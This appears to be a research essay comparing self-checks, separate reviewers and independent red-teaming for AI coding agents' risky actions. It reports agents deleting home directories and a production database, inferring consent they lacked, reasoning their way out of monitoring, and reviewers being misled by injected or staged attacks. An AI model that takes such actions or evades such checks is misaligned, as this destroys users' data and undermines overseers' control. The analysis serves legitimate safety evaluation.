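Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is because the models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at checking other families' answers but worse at rejecting their own wrong ones. These results favour a separate reviewer that runs on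 a different model, though exam answers are only a rough stand-in for tool calls.

### How much the errors of different models overlap

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One way to measure this is error consistency:

k = (o − e)/(1 − e).

Here o is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. A k of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.

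*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure into CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). CAPA has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigns to each answer. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, such as allow or block, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

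Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and for each judge it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the evaluated models' accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If these accuracies carry over to written answers, the judge accepted at least half of the small model's wrong answers, while the minimum for Llama is just under a third. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

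Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

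*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A rule that lets any reviewer block an action would make use of a correct model that the majority outvotes, but it would also block an action whenever any reviewer raised a false alarm.

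Agreement on wrong options can't measure how much the errors of two critics of an action overlap. A critic can be wrong about a dangerous action only by allowing it, so two critics that both miss it always agree. A better measure is how often the second critic misses what the first has missed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to measuring this with recent models. Their judges picked the better of two responses, and they calculated the correlation between the judges' errors. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, they define the effective number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The table shows results for 400 pairs of responses.

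| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies were the most accurate, but their errors overlapped the most. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their error correlation was 0.60 and their accuracy averaged only 71%.

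A correlation of 0.56 between two critics' errors would make the second critic much less useful. Suppose each critic misses a share m of the dangerous actions, and their errors on those actions have correlation ρ. The second then misses m + ρ(1 − m) of the actions that got past the first. If m is 40% and ρ is 0.56, it misses 74% of them, whereas an independent critic would miss 40%. Together, the two critics miss 29% of dangerous actions, compared with 16% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.07, the average that Hossain and colleagues found between a leading commercial model and a small open one, they would together miss about 18%.

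These figures are only illustrative, since the correlations come from choices between texts, not verdicts on actions. Faulty labels may also inflate the measured overlap between the best judges' errors. When a judge is right 92% of the time, even a few wrong labels make up a considerable part of its apparent errors, and every judge that answers those items correctly appears to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label changes had little effect on the estimate, but they tested this on the weaker open models.

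A weaker critic's errors overlap less with those of a strong model, but partly because it also fails on easy cases, so using one isn't a simple solution. A judge that errs on 11% of cases and one that errs on 34% can't have an error correlation above 0.49, however alike they are. In the table, adding weaker judges raises the effective number of judges to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote is less accurate than that of the three strongest commercial judges alone. On the safety dataset, the mixed group was more accurate (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

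A judge from a different model family may still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from the Gemma family shared more errors with a large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen model did. Replacing one judge with a second stage raised accuracy by 10.0 points where error consistency between them was lowest (0.34) and by 3.0 points where it was highest (0.65). This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six set-ups and two judges. Errors may vary more between people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

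For reviews of finished work, a second model did add something. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had 30 pieces with planted errors reviewed by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written them, and by three models from other developers (GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5). Song defined the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two fresh reviews by Claude overlapped by 52%, compared with 41% for one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4.

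One review by each of these two models found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The smaller version of Gemini was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The comparison counts only errors found, not false objections.

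## What deployed coding agents show

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both check risky actions before they run. In both products, a separate reviewer decides whether an action goes ahead, rather than the agent that proposed it. The two companies' published figures are the best evidence on how a critic that can block actions performs in everyday use, and they include one test of a second review of the same action. They don't show how well self-testing works, because neither company reports how well its agent would have judged its own proposals.

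### Approval fatigue

Both products originally left the decision to the user. Anthropic calls the inattention that sets in after many prompts "approval fatigue". In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading permission prompts, since most commands are harmless. Codex's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This gap is stronger evidence that they aren't reading the prompts, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

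Many users also weaken the check or turn it off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. OpenAI found similar habits in its internal traffic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions "a sizable minority" of users who had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Without an automated reviewer, these users would probably have no review at all.

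### How the two reviewers work

Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and its reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs immediately. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second verdict determines whether the action runs.

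OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. Actions within those limits run without review. To go beyond them, the agent has to request approval, and a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a reviewer instead of the user. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job.

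| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' results |
| What it doesn't read | The agent's messages and the tools' results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
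| How it gets further facts | The program supplies a few, such as the state of the Git repository | It can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| After one block | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session: the user takes over | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews: the agent's turn ends |

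When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' results to its reviewer's input, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because the agent's own account influenced its decisions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages therefore prevents many false alarms but causes the reviewer to miss some dangerous actions.

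The restricted input also means the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer that can't see the search results can't tell whose job this is. Auto mode would block the deletion anyway, since the user never named that job. By August, Anthropic had begun to give the reviewer selected facts. It now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. These checks are probes in the sense used here, except that the program runs them and the agent doesn't control what they return.

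Codex's reviewer sees more and can investigate, but it reads text that an attacker could have written. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs on the same overeager actions, so it isn't clear which design does worse.

The two companies emphasise different reasons for separating the roles. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to finish the user's task comes under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, and that a separate model call is easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. Anthropic is concerned that the agent could persuade its reviewer. Both arguments are consistent with the experiments in which models rated their own actions too leniently, but neither company has reported results for an agent that reviews its own actions.

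A separate reviewer may still share the agent's errors, because each reviewer comes from the same company as the agent it reviews. When OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended.

When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted looks authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the instruction when the first agent hands it over, and reviews all of the second agent's actions before the results come back. A self-test would need similar checks, or the second agent would treat the first agent's instruction as permission.

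### What happens after a block

When either product blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, not a workaround that reaches the same result. Most false alarms therefore add only a single retry. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of its denials.

But each retry also gives a dangerous action another chance to get past the reviewer, which helps explain why both products count denials. Codex resets its count of consecutive denials after any other outcome, which is presumably why it also has a limit of ten denials in the last 50 reviews.

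When the reviewer denies an action, a Codex user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then assesses the retry with the user's approval attached, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### A second look at blocked actions

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

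| | False-alarm rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had blocked. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, which raises the miss rate.

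In the self-test described earlier, a block in any round stops the action, whereas auto mode stops an action only if both stages block it. Auto mode's second stage can therefore only reduce false alarms and add misses. A self-test with several rounds depends on catching dangerous actions that an earlier round approved, and auto mode's results don't show how many a second look would catch.

Whether Anthropic's trade is good depends on how rare and how harmful dangerous actions are. If ten in 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous, the second look prevents about 800 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through. That is probably worth it for ordinary programming, where a saved copy limits most damage. A company that lets an agent delete customer databases might keep the filter's result for those deletions and have a person check them.

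The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore contains no overeager actions that everybody overlooked. If those are also harder for a model to notice, the true miss rate is higher. The lower miss rate on artificial data leaks suggests that invented cases can be easier than real ones, although the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

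For a self-test, Anthropic's account of the misses matters more than the exact rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated it as a general permission. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

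This weakens the case for self-tests on questions of permission, which had seemed the easiest for a critic to settle. Auto mode's reviewer has the user's words, little else to distract it, and instructions to read them narrowly, yet its most common mistakes are about consent. A critic in the agent's own conversation has the same words plus the agent's reasons for reading them generously. It would help if the critic asked whether the user named this operation on this target, rather than whether the user approved. If the user didn't name it, the critic could refer the decision to the user. Users would then get more questions, which would raise the risk of approval fatigue.

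### The comparison with people

Anthropic's August study directly compared the reviewer with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

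The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of verdicts overlap, and the remaining counts can be calculated from that.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester reviewing commands after auto mode would have stopped very few additional ones. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to notice too, so even a human and a model can make the same errors.

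The study also provides the clearest evidence of approval fatigue. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session. This suggests that a self-test should work best if it rarely hands decisions to a person, because users are more likely to read a question when they have seen only a few that day.

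The gap between 13.6% and 89% probably exaggerates how badly owners of real systems would do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no files of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions from March came from real work and looked like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison and published the results. None of this suggests that habitual clicking is a good check, but the study doesn't show how auto mode compares with a careful engineer who reads one command before it reaches a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

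A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 (equivalent to deleting rows from a production database), appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

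The stakes in these sessions were real, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People who insist on approving each command may work on more delicate systems, where the same mistake counts as more severe. Auto mode sessions may also be flagged more often for minor problems, which would lower the share of flagged sessions with serious harm even if the mode prevented nothing. The difference is consistent with the controlled study, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the improvement.

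### What Codex's figures add

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant interrupting someone for all 720.

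With a well-placed trigger, over 90% of the actions in the snapshot needed no verdict. The snapshot doesn't measure how accurate the verdicts were. Some of the seven denials may have been false alarms, and some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous. In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily errors, because people approve requests so readily.

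OpenAI had to use synthetic cases for dangerous actions because its internal traffic contains too few real ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It therefore missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode. The difference doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer, because Anthropic measured its rate on real actions and the two companies' cases don't overlap.

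Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. It could evade a self-test in the same ways. OpenAI says that internally it combines Auto-review with a restricted sandbox and a list of network destinations that the agent may reach.

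The newer figures mostly measure the agents rather than the reviewers. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better agents cause fewer accidents, but a larger share of the reviewer's blocks will be false alarms unless the false-alarm rate falls too. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't update the 17% miss rate from March, although the company has since changed the reviewer. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, beyond the coding agent.

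### The deleted home directories

In July 2026 several developers reported that Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. In the best-known case, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his home directory, the folder for a user's personal files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was using a high-autonomy mode for a cleanup task. A sub-agent that Codex had started for a review reportedly misread $HOME, the variable for the home directory, and issued a command to delete the whole folder. Shumer stopped it too late. This sub-agent was part of the working system and is separate from Auto-review.

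Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described the usual cause of the file deletions in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The model tries to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder, then deletes the real home directory by mistake. He said this mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review on. The accident therefore doesn't count as a miss by the reviewer. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, though it had known of a related tendency. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* points out that the model's published safety documentation describes it looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions when it could have asked the user.

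We can only guess whether a self-test would have prevented the deletion. The agent seems to have believed that it was removing a temporary folder. If so, a critic with the same belief could have approved the deletion in every round. A probe could have checked where the command would point when it ran, by printing the full path and listing a few of the files there. Family photos or tax records in that list would have shown that the folder wasn't temporary. The probe would have had to run in the same shell session as the deletion, because a variable can have different values in different sessions.

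Even that may have been unnecessary in Shumer's case. The command in the incident report contains the literal path, and on a Mac a folder directly under "/Users" is normally somebody's home directory. A fresh copy of the model, shown only this command and the request to clean up, would have had a fair chance of noticing this. But the agent's own conversation included talk of a temporary folder, which made the same path look harmless.

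OpenAI's eventual fix resembles the probe. In August the company changed Codex so that a deletion command verifies its target before it runs, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a news digest that relays The Decoder's reporting. For a known error like this one, a fixed check takes less computation than a critic and doesn't depend on judgement. A critic is more useful for errors that nobody has written a check for.

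### The deleted database

The other accident happened in April 2026. A company founder said that an agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The agent ran on a Claude Opus model. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) retells the case and links to a Live Science report whose headline quotes the agent's later confession: "I violated every principle I was given."

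The agent could evidently recognise the violation, but its confession is poor evidence that a self-test would have worked. The agent wrote it after the database was gone, and a model that knows the outcome needs much less insight than one that has to predict it. Models also tend to give way when challenged, even when they were right, so the agent might have confessed in much the same words after a deletion that its instructions allowed. Tang and colleagues' results do suggest that a self-test could have worked, because their agents often took actions whose risks they could identify.

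Any account of what the self-test would have needed to know is again conjecture. To judge the effect of the call, it would have needed to learn from the cloud provider that live customers depended on this database and that the same call would remove the backups. The second fact is easy to overlook, because backups are the usual reason to think that a deletion can be undone. A critic arguing from memory might even have cited them in favour of going ahead. Judging permission would have required less information. If no message from the user mentioned deleting this database, the critic could have blocked the call without knowing anything about backups, provided that it didn't infer consent from the wider task, as auto mode's reviewer sometimes does.

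An agent that knows a rule may not follow it when it gets in the way. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing ordinary engineering work had considered a safety requirement and found reasons not to follow it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

Lambert's solution takes the decision away from the model. In the assistant he built for himself, the program holds every tool call that could change something until he confirms it in the app. It treats any tool not explicitly marked as read-only as able to make changes, and it runs exactly the call he saw. He argues that this control would have stopped the database deletion. It would have prevented the agent from acting alone, but whether the founder would have refused depends on what the prompt showed and how many other prompts he had approved that day. Confirming every change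 is practical for a personal assistant that adds entries to a food log, but it would bring back approval fatigue with a coding agent that issues hundreds of commands.

### Accidents during cleanup and testing

Several of these accidents happened during cleanups. Shumer had asked for one. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that GPT-5.6 Sol began one after finishing his task correctly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. An agent can easily regard the deletions in a cleanup as routine, so a trigger should depend on the command rather than on how important the agent considers the step.

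TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an agent that deleted files despite taking precautions. A developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a copy of a project. The agent wrote its own cleanup script, based on an older copy with 7,332 files, and included safeguards against deleting linked folders. The safeguards didn't cover the folders nested further down, and the script removed 55,550 files in under two minutes. The account is hard to confirm because it comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. If it is accurate, a critic who asked whether the script had safeguards would have been told, truthfully, that it did, but a dry run that only counted the files would have found more than seven times as many as the agent had reason to expect.

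One accident began with something very close to an adversarial self-test. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each of his agents a temporary folder and delete it afterwards. Without being asked, Fable started a new copy of itself to attack the script and look for faults, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. That model tested whether the script would reject dangerous targets, including the home directory, and the script correctly identified them as dangerous. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that held the dangerous target, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, though he later recovered most of it.

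Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have noticed the reused variable, which is possible but untested. The more general fault was that the test used in the critique could itself delete files. The critique addressed the right question and reached the right answer, but the test was a high-risk operation and needed the same restrictions as the script under review. Such a test can run in a sandbox, with a throwaway folder in place of the real home directory, so that a mistake in the cleanup step deletes nothing valuable.

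## How independent red-teaming compares

When Claude Fable started a copy of itself to attack Guillemot's script, it was red-teaming its own work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. The definition doesn't require the attackers to be independent, so a company that attacks its own product is also red-teaming. OpenAI does this with Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues report that both people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't authorized.

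### What independence can mean

*FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts evaluators by their relation to the developer. First-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract, and third-party evaluators are independent. It argues that including third parties brings in more people, covers more kinds of fault, avoids conflicts of interest and speeds up the response to new problems. This classification leaves out what the evaluator knows and which model does the work, and both matter when comparing independent red-teaming with self-testing.

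Human red-teamers can bring knowledge that the model lacks or doesn't apply. For example, a database administrator may know from experience that one call can delete a database along with its backups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects outside assessors to confirm safety claims, test them with different methods and supply missing expertise. Using another model as the critic can also help, but the errors of leading models overlap so much that choosing one from a different developer does little to ensure that it will catch what the first model missed.

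Limiting what a reviewer sees can help or hurt the review. Auto mode's reviewer is harder to persuade because it never reads the agent's explanations, but outside evaluators often know too little. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to model details and given them very short deadlines.

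An evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay its first "embedded" evaluator, Accenture, whose staff get access comparable to an employee's. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares these conflicts of interest to those in financial auditing. The remedies it lists include pooled funding, assignments that a regulator rotates among auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

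When the critic is itself a model, its training and instructions play roughly the role that incentives play for a person. A separate reviewer isn't under the agent's pressure to finish the task, but it is still subject to the developer's interest in a product that rarely interrupts people.

Evaluators' freedom to publish is still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that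 evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Developers can still use private findings to improve a reviewer, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database can't take an unpublished miss rate into account.

An evaluator can be free to publish and still depend on others to run the tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) therefore require the ability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep doing so, as well as free judgement and free communication. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, for example, built new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models. A red team that could not run the tests itself would have to rely on the developer's claim that a repair had worked.

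A same-conversation check has none of these kinds of independence. A fresh-context check changes the information the checker sees, and a separate reviewer can also be a different model. None of the three involves other people or anyone who could publish an unwelcome result.

### Two different jobs

| | Self-test | Independent red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Just before the action runs | Before release, or at intervals afterwards |
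| What it examines | One real action | A class of failures, through many staged actions |
| Who chooses the attack | The model that proposed the action | People or models outside the team and the agent |
| What it knows of the situation | The user's words, the exact command and whatever a probe returns | The test environment and what the developer discloses, but not the later action |
| Cost | At least one more model call per round, plus delay, for every high-risk operation | Days or weeks of specialist work per campaign, and nothing per action afterwards |
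| What it yields | A verdict: allow, block or narrow | Examples of failures, estimated error rates and advice on repairs |

A separate reviewer such as auto mode is closer to self-testing than to independent red-teaming, because it judges one action at a time and must do so before the action runs. It differs from self-testing in that the agent isn't its own critic.

An agent that performs ten times as many high-risk operations needs ten times as many self-tests, while the same red-team campaign can cover all of them. But the campaign's results go out of date sooner. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, tools and setting that the evaluators examined. A new model, or access to another payment system, can make last month's result unreliable.

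The choice of attacker also affects how many faults a test finds. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found that an agent was good at critiquing attacks on itself but poor at proposing them. Attacks succeeded 63.2% of the time when the proposals came from outside and 46.2% when the agent made its own.

### Which method suits which cause

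The published exercises on auto mode and Auto-review don't compare red-teaming with self-tests for each of the four causes of dangerous actions, so the judgements below are inferences from how the two methods work.

When an agent is overeager, a self-test is probably more likely than red-teaming to stop a particular action, because it examines the exact command alongside the user's request. Red-teaming is more likely to expose the flaw behind repeated misses, such as a critic that approves any tidying action when the user has asked the agent to "clean up". Staged attacks may still be poorly suited to testing for overeagerness, because people trying to break a system tend to invent something more sinister than misplaced helpfulness.

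A self-test with a good probe is better than a red team at catching honest mistakes, because the agent can look up the relevant fact when it needs it. A red team in a test environment can't learn who will own a branch next month, but it can discover that the agent regularly skips the lookup, and the developer can then require it.

Independent red-teaming tests defences against prompt injection better than self-testing does, because a red team can adapt its instructions to the defences it meets, as real attackers do. Keeping the planted instructions from the reviewer helps, but only trying to get around that protection can show how well it works.

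Neither self-testing nor independent red-teaming is reliable against a misaligned model, though red-teaming has a better chance of exposing the danger. In control red-teaming, a person or another model plays the part of a misaligned agent and tries to get harmful actions past a separate monitor. This tests the monitor without waiting for a model to reveal a hidden goal. It is less useful for evaluating a self-test, because a role-play with an ordinary critic doesn't show how a critic that shared the agent's goal would judge the agent's actions.

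### Two weeks of attacks on auto mode

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial of auto mode. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three methods: injecting failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, running fixed benchmarks, and control red-teaming with actions the agent hadn't produced itself.

Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and suggested how to strengthen the reviewer. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, namely the repository facts mentioned earlier and rules for handling sensitive data. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out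 attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set matters because a developer can fix the examples it has seen without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, if a shared attack deletes a folder called "archive", a rule about that name will stop the same attack next time, and the reviewer will pass the retest without getting better at recognising dangerous deletions. Improvement on attacks the developer hasn't seen is evidence that the fix works more generally.

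Chance could explain some of the drop in misses, because a reviewer's verdict on the same attack can vary from run to run even without any repair. Suppose the held-out set also started with a 12% miss rate, so that the reviewer at first missed 12 of 100 attacks. Half of those 12 became catches, and about two of the other 88 became misses, which leaves about eight misses. If chance alone had turned six misses into catches, it should have turned about six catches into misses as well. Only about two catches became misses, so most of the gain is probably real.

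The estimated eight misses are slightly more than the overall miss rate of 7% would give. Rounding could explain the difference, but the reviewer may also have improved more on the attacks Anthropic had seen. The change on the held-out set is therefore better evidence of improvement than the overall fall from 12% to 7%, which includes both seen and held-out attacks.

Repeating the exercise would probably bring smaller gains. If each campaign fixed half of the remaining misses but turned 2% of the catches into misses, the miss rate would level off at 0.02/(0.5 + 0.02), or 3.8%. This is only an illustration, since the remaining faults may be harder to repair than the first ones.

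Anthropic's account leaves out how many attacks Apollo used and how the changes affected the false-alarm rate. The missing false-alarm rate matters more, because a reviewer can miss fewer attacks simply by blocking more actions of every kind. The extra context is a reason to expect that the reviewer's judgement also improved, but without that rate outsiders can't tell how much it improved and how much the reviewer just became stricter. Anthropic also warns against applying the 7% to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

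Two of Apollo's lessons also apply to a self-test. The first concerns when to step in. If an agent writes a dangerous script in the morning and runs it in the afternoon, blocking it in the morning may stop harmless work, but waiting until the afternoon leaves only one chance to catch the danger. The second concerns how to get informed consent from someone who has left an agent running for hours or days. If a self-test leaves the decision to an absent user, the task will be held up until that person returns.

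### Seventy-two scenarios, ten times each

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection in both Claude Code and Codex. Because Anthropic commissioned the work, Trajectory Labs is a second-party evaluator on *FLARE-AI*'s scale, although it withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as a success if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

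| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% each |
| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

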